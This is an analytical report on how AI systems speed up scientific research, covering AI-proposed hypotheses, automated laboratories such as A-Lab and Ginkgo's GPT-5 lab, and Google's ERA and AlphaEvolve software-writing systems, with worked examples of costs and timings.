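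No public evidence settles whether Claude drew on a general ability to spot repeated DNA or on a memory of one team's notes. Yoon and colleagues traced its behaviour to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA, which fits the first explanation better. But all six authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

It is also unclear how independently the AI worked. The agents ran the search without human help, but people then read the reports and directed the analysis, while Claude wrote and ran the code. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

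Other critics accepted the finding but not the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part. The 25-year gap between the discovery of CRISPR and its use in gene editing supports this. Philosophers also disagree about the word. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the view that only a being with real understanding can discover something. They count work as a discovery if it closes a gap in knowledge. ART would pass this test as a description of a new pattern, but the larger question of what the system is for is still open.

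The effect on the speed of progress depends more on how much sooner the knowledge arrived than on who gets the credit. If Mestre's team was about to publish, Anthropic brought ART forward by months at most. The 21 hours may matter more. If a similar search costs little and works for other families of enzymes, biologists could soon have hundreds of such puzzles, each needing laboratory work to solve.

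### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared AI and human ideas for research on language models under equal conditions, which none of the projects above did. They asked 49 researchers to write one idea each and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same seven topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide which ones came from the AI. In blind reviews by 79 researchers, the AI ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility.

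In 2025 the same three researchers published a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either a person or the AI. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

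This is the best-designed study of the question, and it should lower confidence in claims that rest only on ratings, such as those based on Co-Scientist's Elo scores. But it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations behind current models, so it is weak evidence of how good AI ideas are today. The reasons for the gap will stay relevant for longer.

A reviewer reading a proposal has to guess whether it will work, and can rate a confident, unusual plan highly. After 100 hours of work on the project, the reviewer can see whether the method beat a simple alternative. A proposal can also prove less novel on closer inspection. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24% closely copied or borrowed heavily from existing work.

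Selection makes the problem worse. Si and colleagues had the AI write about 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and used a model to rank them. Picking the top of a long list favours ideas that the judge has overrated. If the true quality of ideas and the error in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 30 ideas will have an average score of about 2.9 but an average quality of only 1.4. When a person submits a single idea, it has not been selected this way, so its score is less inflated. Human reviewers will repeat the ranking model's error only if they favour the same surface features, which they probably often do because the model learned from human writing.

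Protein design provides a more recent test. A binder is a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, reports that two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a usual rate that Anthropic estimates at 10 to 15%. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts on some*.

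At those rates, a laboratory needs to test three to five designs for each binder instead of seven to ten. This is evidence of a higher hit rate, although the usual figure comes from other targets, which may have been harder. Any improvement probably comes partly from the Software route, because protein designers rely on learned simulators to predict whether a design will fold and bind.

As in the hypothetical laboratory project, testing designs in batches means that a higher hit rate increases the number of hits more than it shortens the work. If designs succeed or fail independently, a batch of 20 has a 92% chance of containing at least one binder at a hit rate of 12%, and more than 99% at 28%. The better designs mostly save money or give the laboratory several binders to choose from.

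### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

AI has sped up progress in mathematics far more than in any of these laboratory projects. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The best earlier year had four, so the recent annual rate is 16 times the old record.

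Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the AI results must therefore have needed an argument. This is evidence against the explanation that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can do by trying many cases.

The difference between mathematics and biology is partly a matter of cost. If producing a candidate costs g, checking it costs c, and a share p of candidates is right, then each success costs on average

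(g + c) / p

AI-generated hypotheses have to be right much more often in biology than in mathematics, because they cost more to test. As an invented example, suppose an attempt at a proof costs $1 to produce and almost nothing to check, because a program can verify each step. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a proof costs $10,000. If each candidate in biology needs a $5,000 laboratory test, a success costs $50 million at the same hit rate. Half of the candidates would have to work to bring that down to $10,000.

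The mathematics count is strong evidence that AI can now produce original ideas that had escaped experts for decades. It seems to weaken Elemento's doubt that AI can go beyond recombining known facts, at least in mathematics. It also shows that a shortage of good ideas was the bottleneck there, and that progress jumped once AI supplied them.

The number of mathematical problems AI has solved is a much poorer guide to how fast biology will progress than to how fast mathematics will. A mathematical problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but nobody can deduce what ART does from its DNA sequence alone if the relevant facts about phages are still unknown. A proof is also both the idea and its validation, so an AI that writes one has completed most of the research, while a drug hypothesis completes only one stage. Even within mathematics, the count may overstate progress on less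 famous problems, because AI companies compete to solve the famous ones.

Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that a flood of hypotheses could slow science down if researchers have no reliable way to verify them. A laboratory that can run 15 tests benefits from a list of 3,000 candidates only if the ranking is good, and the tests of Co-Scientist and Robin did not examine the ranking. Testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones would show how good the ranking is, and would require only a few more dishes of cells.

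AI also has more results to learn from when hypotheses can be checked quickly. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a system for biomedical research has to learn from results that are few, late and noisy. Robin had two rounds of tests and about 15 drugs to learn from in its work on macular degeneration, whereas a program looking for a proof can make thousands of failed attempts in an afternoon and learn from each one.

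## Automated laboratories that run their own experiments

In Robin's search for an eye drug, people carried out every test, and the search had only two rounds. An automated laboratory, where robots run the experiments and software chooses the next one, could fit in many more rounds. The Hypothesis route includes testing ideas as well as proposing them, so in fields like biology and materials science its value depends heavily on how much time such laboratories save.

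### How a closed loop chooses experiments

In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and instruments measure the result. The software then updates its model of how the result depends on the conditions and chooses again. The loop is closed if the results change the software's next choice.

The best rule for choosing the next experiment depends on the goal (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2026). To decide between rival hypotheses, the software looks for a test on which they predict different results. To find the best recipe, it often uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a curve to the results so far, with a margin of error that widens where there are few measurements, and then tries conditions that have a good chance of beating the current best.

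A small invented example shows what careful choosing saves. Suppose the yield of a compound rises with furnace temperature up to a peak and then falls, and a laboratory wants the best of 64 temperature settings. A grid search tries all 64. The alternative is to test two neighbouring settings and see which gives more, because the peak must lie on that side. If every setting is equally likely to be the peak, and a share p of them lies on the cooler side, the expected information from the comparison, in bits, is

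H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Comparing settings 4 and 5 gives only 0.34 bits, since the peak is almost certain to be on the hotter side. Comparing 32 and 33 gives 1 bit, the maximum, and halves the number of candidates. If the laboratory always picks the most informative pair, five comparisons (ten runs) leave two candidates. It has already tested at least one of those, so it needs at most 11 runs instead of 64.

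Real measurements are noisy, so a search in the lab needs repeated measurements. But the advantage over a grid search grows quickly with the number of things to vary. A mixture of 20 ingredients, each at one of three levels, has about 3.5 billion versions, too many for a grid search to cover.

However, the 11 runs come in six rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one ends. A laboratory with 64 furnaces could finish the whole grid in one round. One with eight furnaces could find the peak in three rounds, with fewer than 20 runs. Choosing experiments carefully saves samples, but it saves time only when the laboratory can't run them all at once.

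### From Adam to A-Lab

Ross King's group in Wales tested this way of choosing experiments in yeast genetics in 2004. Its software chose about as well as people did, and reached the answer at a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth of the cost of picking at random.

The robot scientist Adam, described in *The Automation of Science* (2009), searched for the genes encoding yeast enzymes that had not been matched to a gene. It chose candidate genes by their similarity to genes in other organisms, then measured how yeast lacking each candidate grew on different nutrients. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found statistical support for 12 of the hypotheses. It could start more than 1,000 cultures a day and run them in parallel, but it did not make the yeast grow faster, and each culture grew for up to five days.

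A later robot, Eve, screened compounds for new drugs. According to Xu and colleagues, letting the software choose compounds beat standard screening in an economic model. This is weaker evidence than an experiment comparing the two methods directly.

A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, mixes and bakes powders to make inorganic compounds. It identifies the products by X-ray diffraction, in which the way a crystal scatters X-rays shows how its atoms are arranged. In November 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Most came from the first recipes, which software had derived from published ones. Only six came from the closed loop, in which A-Lab used the results of failed attempts to revise its recipes and try again.

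Chemists at Princeton and University College London soon disputed the result. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each reported success and concluded that two thirds were probably known compounds in a disordered form. In a disordered crystal, two metals share the same positions at random instead of each occupying its own regular positions. The prediction software had proposed ordered versions, and the two forms can have very similar X-ray patterns.

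In early 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team published *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been in the training data. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%, down from 71%.

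The correction drops the claim of novelty but mostly upholds the identifications. The new analysis is more credible because *Nature*'s reviewers checked it, but the disagreement with the critics over disorder is too large for the corrected count to settle. The problem isn't unique to A-Lab. MatterGen, Microsoft's model for proposing crystals, "predicts compounds from the training dataset", according to the title of a paper by Juelsholt cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026).

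A-Lab now runs experiments at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work halts and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the fault. Xu and colleagues argue that laboratories should count valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because throughput can rise while the evidence gets no better. A-Lab's case supports their argument, since the correction to its 17-day run took more than two years.

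### GPT-5 and the protein mixtures

The largest recent experiment is a search for a cheaper way to do cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells, plus added DNA, salts and other ingredients. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI and Ginkgo both sell the technology the paper describes.

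GPT-5 designed the mixtures and used each round's results to design the next. Robots moved plates of tiny wells between instruments, filled the wells, kept them warm and measured how much protein each mixture made. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. GPT-5 made serious design errors on only two of 480 plates. On one of them, a mistake in converting units left every well with nothing but two sugars.

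People still prepared and loaded the ingredients, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. They changed some stock solutions so the machines could measure them out more precisely, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed. After the third round, they also improved the bacterial extract and switched to a different DNA design.

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for a recipe that Olsen and colleagues published in 2025, and made 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices as Olsen's group but took the 2025 recipe's results from the publication instead of running it alongside their own. The results for their best mixture come from tubes that people filled by hand. The same mixture made about a tenth as much protein in the robots' smallest wells, probably because less oxygen reached it.

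GPT-5's share of the saving is hard to work out. Extract and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe, and the standard protocol fixed the amount of both, using 17% less extract and 42% less DNA than Olsen's group. From the published figures, the cost per litre fell by about $390, and cheaper reagents account for only about $65 of that. GPT-5 deserves credit for finding mixtures that made more protein from less extract. But performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 had the better extract and DNA, internet access and Olsen's paper all at once.

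The project also had no comparison group in which ordinary optimisation software chose the mixtures. It offers some evidence on ranking, which the tests of Co-Scientist and Robin did not examine. In the first three rounds, another language model graded GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without grading.

### Growing crystals and connecting instruments

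Google's experiments in August 2026 covered less of the loop. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor that grows thin films by letting hot gases react on a surface. They first sought a safer way to make an MXene, a sheet-like metal carbide that chemists usually produce with hazardous etching. The reactor produced a layered material with a similar structure, but the team has not confirmed the arrangement of its atoms. Producing it took 25 rounds of human feedback, according to the technology site TechFeed.

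In a second test, the model Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment. The adapted recipes produced single layers of three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂, each on the first attempt. TechFeed reports that this cut the time needed to develop a recipe from days to minutes, though people still loaded the samples by hand. The crystals were smaller and less even than those from fully optimised recipes, and Schmidgall does not know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

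Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. Chemists had grown all three materials many times before, so the model had plenty of published recipes to start from. Each material took only one attempt, so the test shows that the model can write a good first recipe but gives little evidence of how well it learns from results. The model saved days of planning, but the furnace still had to heat up, grow the film and cool down.

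The Model Hardware Standard is meant to make laboratory instruments easier to connect. Instruments from different makers usually can't exchange data, so specialists spend weeks or months connecting them. Anthropic says the standard cuts this to hours or minutes. It gives every device a small program that accepts simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature, and a file listing the device's capabilities and safety limits. Anthropic developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, and opened it to a first group of laboratories in August 2026.

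At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras from three incompatible computers. The researchers became about three times faster at testing how cells or molecules respond to different doses. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. At the drug company Genentech, people had to explain to Claude that errors in a protein test came from foam in the samples, which changing the software would not fix.

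The partners made these before-and-after comparisons themselves, and Anthropic published them to promote the standard, so the threefold figure is a rough guide at best. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* adds that in all four published pilots, the agent produced a fixed script that then ran without it. A control script is a program, so this part of the gain belongs to the Software route, even though it speeds up laboratory tests.

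### Which delays robots remove

The time a search takes can be written as

total time = number of rounds × (handling time + waiting time)

Handling time is the time between one result and the next test that goes to analysing data, planning, mixing and carrying samples, or that passes while samples sit untouched overnight. Waiting time is the time the sample itself needs, such as for cells to grow. Robots reduce handling time, and better choices of experiments reduce the number of rounds, but neither changes the waiting time in each round.

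If people needed six days of handling per round and robots needed half a day (both figures are invented), the benefit of using robots would quickly disappear as tests got slower.

| Test | Waiting time | Round with people, days | Round with robots, days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein mixture | 20 hours | 6.8 | 1.3 | 5.1x |
| Small battery cell, 80 cycles | 7 days | 13 | 7.5 | 1.7x |
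| Mouse study | 6 months | 186 | 180.5 | 1.03x |
| Clinical trial with follow-up | 2 years | 736 | 730.5 | 1.01x |

Biology hardly limited the speed of the Ginkgo experiment. The mixtures usually needed 20 hours to react, so six rounds required about five days of waiting in a six-month project. Even the last three rounds, which took two months, averaged about 20 days each. Much of the remaining time went to running dozens of plates per round, finding ingredients and improving the extract. Plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because the robots were busy. Such a laboratory could therefore become much faster without any change in the biology.

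In the hypothetical laboratory project, experiments took 45 of the 100 weeks. If half of that time is handling and robots do it ten times faster, the project takes about 80 weeks, a speed-up of 1.25x. Adding hypotheses that come ten times faster and succeed twice as often raises the speed-up to 1.71x, compared with 1.46x for the same hypotheses without robots.

Some delays come from institutions. Blekhman lists queues for sequencing machines and shared instruments, months of negotiation over data and materials, and the years it can take to recruit patients for a study. Robots can shorten a queue if a laboratory buys enough of them, but an ethics board still has to meet. Institutions could shorten some delays without any new technology. The American drug regulator, for example, aims to review a standard application in ten months and a priority one in six, and it could change either target.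 But faster reviews carry a risk that faster robots do not, because the regulator uses part of the review time to check whether a drug is safe.

### Whether parallel tests make up for slow ones

Companies that build automated laboratories argue that the number of tests matters more than the speed of each. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly, who runs Ginkgo, credits the paper's result to working around the clock and sharing data across a hundred parallel hypotheses. He expects automation to shift a budget from 95% overhead, such as staff and buildings, to 90% reagents, and to yield ten times more data per dollar.

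The furnace example supports part of this argument. If each run took six months, six rounds would take three years, while a laboratory that ran all 64 at once would finish in six months. But running tests in parallel can't make a search shorter than one round, and it uses more material. With ten mice per test, the single round would need 640 mice, while the careful search would need at most 110.

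For problems with many ingredients, even a huge laboratory needs several rounds of experiments. Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures would cover about 0.001% of the 3.5 billion versions of a 20-ingredient recipe. Later rounds also test ideas nobody would have had at the start. Robin proposed ripasudil only after a related drug had worked, and a larger first batch would have included it only by luck.

Testing more patients in parallel shortens some clinical trials more than others. If a trial must record a set number of heart attacks, following twice as many patients can get it there in about half the time. But finding out whether a treatment is still safe after five years takes five years, however many patients are enrolled.

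Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) accepts that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive to build and are at an early stage. The company is investing in such laboratories itself, so it has little reason to understate their promise. It expects the build-out to cost more than any single laboratory can afford and wants governments to pay for shared ones. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network.

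Kelly's figures apply to a laboratory that is already running and has enough work to keep it fully used. Ginkgo's robots handle liquids in plates of a standard size, which suits much of biochemistry. A laboratory that bakes powders needs different machines, and one that dissects animals or repairs a telescope would gain little from either kind. The Model Hardware Standard does not yet work with devices that lack a programming interface.

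### Predicting a slow result early

Software can sometimes avoid most of the wait for a slow experiment by predicting the result from early data. In 2020, Peter Attia, Aditya Grover and colleagues looked for ways to charge a battery in ten minutes without wearing it out. They had 224 charging schedules to compare, and running a cell until it fails can take more than a month. Their model predicted each cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles, and Bayesian optimisation chose which schedules to try next. The search took 16 days, compared with the more than 500 days needed to test every schedule to failure on the same equipment.

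Better choices and the early predictions each contributed to that saving. The cells aged no faster, but the laboratory could stop most tests after a few days. The model was trained on cells that Attia and several of the same colleagues had previously run to failure, so they had already waited through the full ageing process. A new battery chemistry might fail differently, and researchers would then need new full-length tests before they could trust the predictions.

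## Tests of AI-written scientific software

The battery search took only 16 days because a program could predict a cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) writes programs like this automatically. In *Peer Review File*, the correspondence with referees that *Nature* published alongside the ERA paper, the ERA team cites a 2009 study as finding that scientists spend over 30% of their time writing such programs. If 30% is right, Amdahl's law implies that instant programming would make research at most 1.43 times faster, so a bigger gain would have to come from better programs.

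### How ERA searches for a program

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe how ERA works. *Nature* published the revised paper in May 2026. The user supplies a scorable task, meaning one whose result a computer can grade with a number, along with data and a short starting program. ERA then repeats four steps:

1. It picks one of the programs it has so far.
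2. A language model reads that program, its score and its output, and writes a changed version.
3. ERA runs the new version in a closed-off environment and scores it.
4. It adds the new version to a tree, as a child of the old one.

The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that is now well behind the best. A search of 500 programs for one biology task took about seven hours.

If ERA always extended the best program, it could get stuck making tiny changes to a poor approach. It therefore extends the program u with the highest value of

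rank(u) + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V(u))

The rank runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and n is the number of programs. V(u) is one plus the number of programs descended from u, N is the sum of V over the tree, and c is a constant that the team set to 1. The second term favours programs that ERA has rarely built on. Suppose there are 100 programs and N is 1,000. The best program, with 19 descendants, gets 1 + 0.015 = 1.015. The tenth best, with no descendants, gets 0.909 + 0.158 = 1.067, so ERA extends that one.

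Users can also put research ideas into the prompt, such as a summary of a published method or an instruction to combine two methods. These ideas are guesses about what might work, so ERA mixes the Software route with the Hypothesis route.

### One task from start to finish

Scientists often need to calculate an integral, the area under a curve. Python's standard routine for this, quad, relies on a library from the 1980s and can fail on curves that oscillate forever. Aygün and colleagues collected 38 integrals of such curves that quad got wrong, all from a reference book that gives the exact answers. They used 19 for the search and held back the other 19.

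The starting program simply called quad. The score was

−log(1 + |answer − truth| / |truth|)

so a perfect program would score 0. After a search of 1,000 programs, the best one cut the infinite range into finite pieces, ran quad on each piece and added up the results. The running total of an oscillating curve swings above and below the true value and settles slowly, so the program also used a trick known as Euler's transformation. It averages each pair of neighbouring totals, then averages the averages, and so on.

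This works well for the area under sin(x)/x from zero to infinity, which is π/2, or about 1.571. Integrating from zero to each of the first five multiples of π gives 1.852, 1.418, 1.675, 1.492 and 1.634. Four rounds of averaging neighbouring values give 1.573, within 0.2% of the right answer.

The final program got 17 of the 19 held-back integrals right to within 3%. This is a useful improvement on a routine that had failed on all of them, but 3% is crude for much of physics, and mathematicians have known the trick it uses for centuries. The test was slightly easier than it looks, because one held-back integral has the same formula as one used in the search. The program still tries quad first and switches method only if quad reports a problem, so it can miss errors that quad doesn't report.

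### Results by field

| Task | Measure | Best earlier result | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell biology | Average of 13 metrics, higher is better | ComBat, a published method | 14% higher |
| COVID-19 admissions, 2024–25 season | Weighted interval score, lower is better | 29 | 26 |
| COVID-19 admissions, three weeks in April 2025 | Weighted interval score | 12.85 | 11.63 |
| General time series | Scaled error, lower is better | 0.679 | 0.671 |
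| Satellite images | Overlap with labelled areas, higher is better | 0.762 | 0.82 |
| Zebrafish brain activity | Average error | A model that reads video of the brain | Lower, using two programs |
| Difficult integrals | Number within 3%, out of 19 | 0 | 17 |

The single-cell task is to merge measurements of gene activity from different laboratories, removing technical differences between the batches without erasing real differences between cells. ERA searched on one dataset, and the team then scored the results on six others with 1.7 million cells in total, which guards well against overfitting. At attempt 429, ERA began correcting the data with ComBat before applying another published method, BBKNN, and the best program appeared after this change.

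40 of ERA's 87 programs beat every method on the public leaderboard. These included 35 of the 66 programs that drew mainly on published methods, but only 5 of the 21 based on new ideas from Gemini Deep Research or Co-Scientist. On this task, at least, AI helped more by implementing and combining known ideas than by proposing new ones.

In *Peer Review File*, a referee with expertise in the field calls the top program's gain modest and most of the other programs' gains minimal. The benchmark also has no clear ground truth, because its cell types come from the output of other programs. A program could score well by removing real differences between patients.

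The COVID-19 task was to forecast hospital admissions up to a few weeks ahead, with ranges of uncertainty. The weighted interval score combines penalties for several of these ranges. The penalty for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the true number falls outside it. If a forecaster gives an 80% range of 100 to 150 admissions, the penalty is 50 when the true number is 120, and 150 when it is 160.

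ERA's season average was about 10% better than that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble, which combines forecasts from many expert teams. But Aygün and colleagues made their forecasts after the season, using data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the expert teams had only the figures available each week.

The claim that 14 of ERA's models beat the ensemble rests on just three weeks of forecasts. Harvard SEAS's *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research* wrongly describes them as beating the best CDC models used during the pandemic. In those three weeks, the model that produced the good season average scored 14.39, 12% worse than the ensemble. The best hybrid beat the ensemble and had also come second on earlier data, so its success was probably not just luck.

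Live forecasts are much stronger evidence, because nobody can fit a program to hospital admissions that have not happened yet. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that ERA's forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV ranked at or near the top of the CDC's public leaderboards. Dorfman and Brenner both work at Google, but outsiders can check the rankings.

In the zebrafish task, a program had to predict the activity of 71,721 neurons. ERA's models trained in under two hours on one T4, a graphics chip from 2018, whereas the video model needed 36 hours on 16 much faster chips. ERA's models therefore used at least 288 times fewer chip-hours, a saving that would otherwise have required a very large improvement in hardware. However, each program in the search took 192 minutes to run on average, so a search of 300 programs would use about 960 chip-hours, more than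 the 576 needed to train the video model once. Faster chips would therefore speed up this kind of software development.

### How much the tree search adds

A referee asked whether the tree search beats asking a model for many programs and keeping the best. Aygün and colleagues added this comparison to the final paper. The table gives the scores for flu forecasting, where lower is better. The tree search tried 128 programs, and the simpler method tried 1,000.

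| Model | Best of many independent attempts | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 |

Repeated runs typically differ by about one point, so the search made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The search helped the other models, but GPT-5 without it still did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with it. On the single-cell task, GPT-5 scored slightly higher without the search. Progress on this part of the Software route may therefore depend more on better models than on better search methods.

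One referee also objected that five of the six tasks test prediction, which is engineering rather than scientific discovery, and still recommended against publication after the first revision. In response, the team changed "superhuman" to "expert-level" and dropped a claim of state-of-the-art results on time series, where the leaderboard was out of date and ERA's lead was only about 1%.

Another referee called the released code inadequate because it left out the prompts and scoring set-ups needed to repeat the experiments. Google has since published a reference version of ERA and its best programs, so outsiders can at least inspect those.

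### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also has Gemini rewrite programs and a computer score them. It uses evolution instead of a tree search, keeping a population of programs and producing new ones from the most successful. According to the ERA team, evolutionary systems discard programs that do badly, whereas ERA keeps every version and can return to any of them. ERA also starts from ideas in the scientific literature, while AlphaEvolve's developers built it mainly for mathematics and algorithms. The ERA team told the referees that the two performed about equally well in internal tests, but did not publish the comparison. Both systems need a person to define the score in advance. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) notes this limit for AlphaEvolve.

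Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists the system's scientific results besides its work on chips and lithography. The system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also improved a neural network that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid. The network then found a plan within the grid's limits in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.

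The most relevant result for chemistry comes from Schrödinger, a simulation company and AlphaEvolve customer. It reports that AlphaEvolve made learned force fields roughly four times faster both to train and to use. These are models, trained on quantum calculations, that predict the forces between atoms. Google DeepMind published the figure to promote its product, without giving the baseline or the details of the test.

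A fourfold speed-up would be a big gain, if the figure is right. Cheaper chips would take more than three years to match it at the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in computing per dollar that Roodman and Bye's estimate implies. Schrödinger's machine-learning lead also says that faster force fields let companies screen molecules "in days rather than months". But a fourfold speed-up only cuts three months to about three weeks, so the rest of that saving must come from something else.

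### Programs that solve physical equations

Scientific software does at least three different jobs, and the evidence for AI is uneven across them.

| Job | What the program does | Tests of ERA and AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Turns measurements into results | Single-cell data, satellite images, DNA sequencing |
| Learned simulation | Predicts from past data or past simulations | Epidemics, time series, zebrafish neurons, force fields, power grids |
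| Solving physical equations | Computes what known laws imply | Integrals, simulated neurons, quantum circuits |

ERA's results provide little evidence about equation solvers. The integration routine could be part of such a solver, but it does not simulate anything. The closest test is a side experiment in which the team told ERA to use Jaxley, a library for simulating neurons. ERA's best program simulated each neuron separately with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how electric charge crosses a cell's membrane. It then added a learned correction for the neurons' effects on one another.

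The resulting model was about as accurate as ordinary forecasting methods but did not beat the video model, so the physics did not improve the predictions. ERA did save a lot of programming. Harvard SEAS reports that Qian-Ze Zhu, a doctoral student on the team, would otherwise have needed weeks or months to learn the library.

In its one result of this kind, AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor. The circuits had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones. This is promising, but Google DeepMind does not claim that the simulations beat what an ordinary computer can do.

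Many AI agents for fluid dynamics operate an existing solver rather than write a new one. *AutoFOAM* (2026) presents a typical example. A user describes a flow in plain language, and the agent writes the input files for OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid solver, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Its developers trained it on 252 prompts covering seven families of solver and report that it became better at choosing the right family and at producing a simulation that runs the first time. MDAgent2 and ChatAtom do much the same for molecular dynamics.

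A simulation can run to the end and still be wrong, for example because the grid is too coarse near a wall or the air enters at the wrong speed. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) addresses this problem for wind in cities, where a mistake could mislead the designers of a tall building.

Other projects have AI write the solver itself. *Solver to System* (2026) cites several from 2025 and 2026, including CodePDE and AutoNumerics, and *CAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents that develop reusable engineering solvers. Solver writing suits automatic scoring better than ERA's choice of tasks might suggest. *CAE-Bench* cites a 2002 paper by the engineer Patrick Roache on a method for checking solvers even when nobody knows the solution to the real problem.

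The tester chooses a solution and works backwards to the problem it solves. For example, the equation −u″ = f describes the steady temperature u along a rod with a heat source f. If the tester chooses u = sin(πx), differentiating twice gives f = π² sin(πx). The tester then runs the program with this f and compares its output with sin(πx). With a standard method, the largest error is about 0.0083 on a grid of 10 intervals and 0.0021 on a grid of 20. Halving the spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. If the error only halves, the program probably has a bug.

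An AI could run thousands of such tests without a laboratory. They check whether the program solves its equations correctly, but not whether the equations describe the real rod.

### Rewriting programs that already work

AI can also rewrite an old program in a new language or for a new kind of chip. The old program can be used to score the new one, because it shows what the new one should produce for any input. Jarred Sumner describes an example in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Claude ported it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

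Bun is not a scientific program, so this is only indirect evidence about physics codes, many of which are harder to check after a port. In molecular dynamics, tiny rounding differences grow until two correct programs put the atoms in different places, so a tester has to compare averages such as pressure rather than individual positions. A faithful port also keeps any mistakes in the original program's physics.

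Still, making software easier to port to new chips would make the Hardware route more useful. A laboratory gains nothing from a new chip that cannot run its main program, and rewriting a large simulation by hand can take years.

### When the score misleads

A program can get a high score for the wrong reason. The simplest is luck, which is also a problem when picking the top research idea from a long list. Among 1,000 equally good programs whose scores vary randomly, the best will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Testing the winner on new data exposes this, as the six extra datasets did in the single-cell task.

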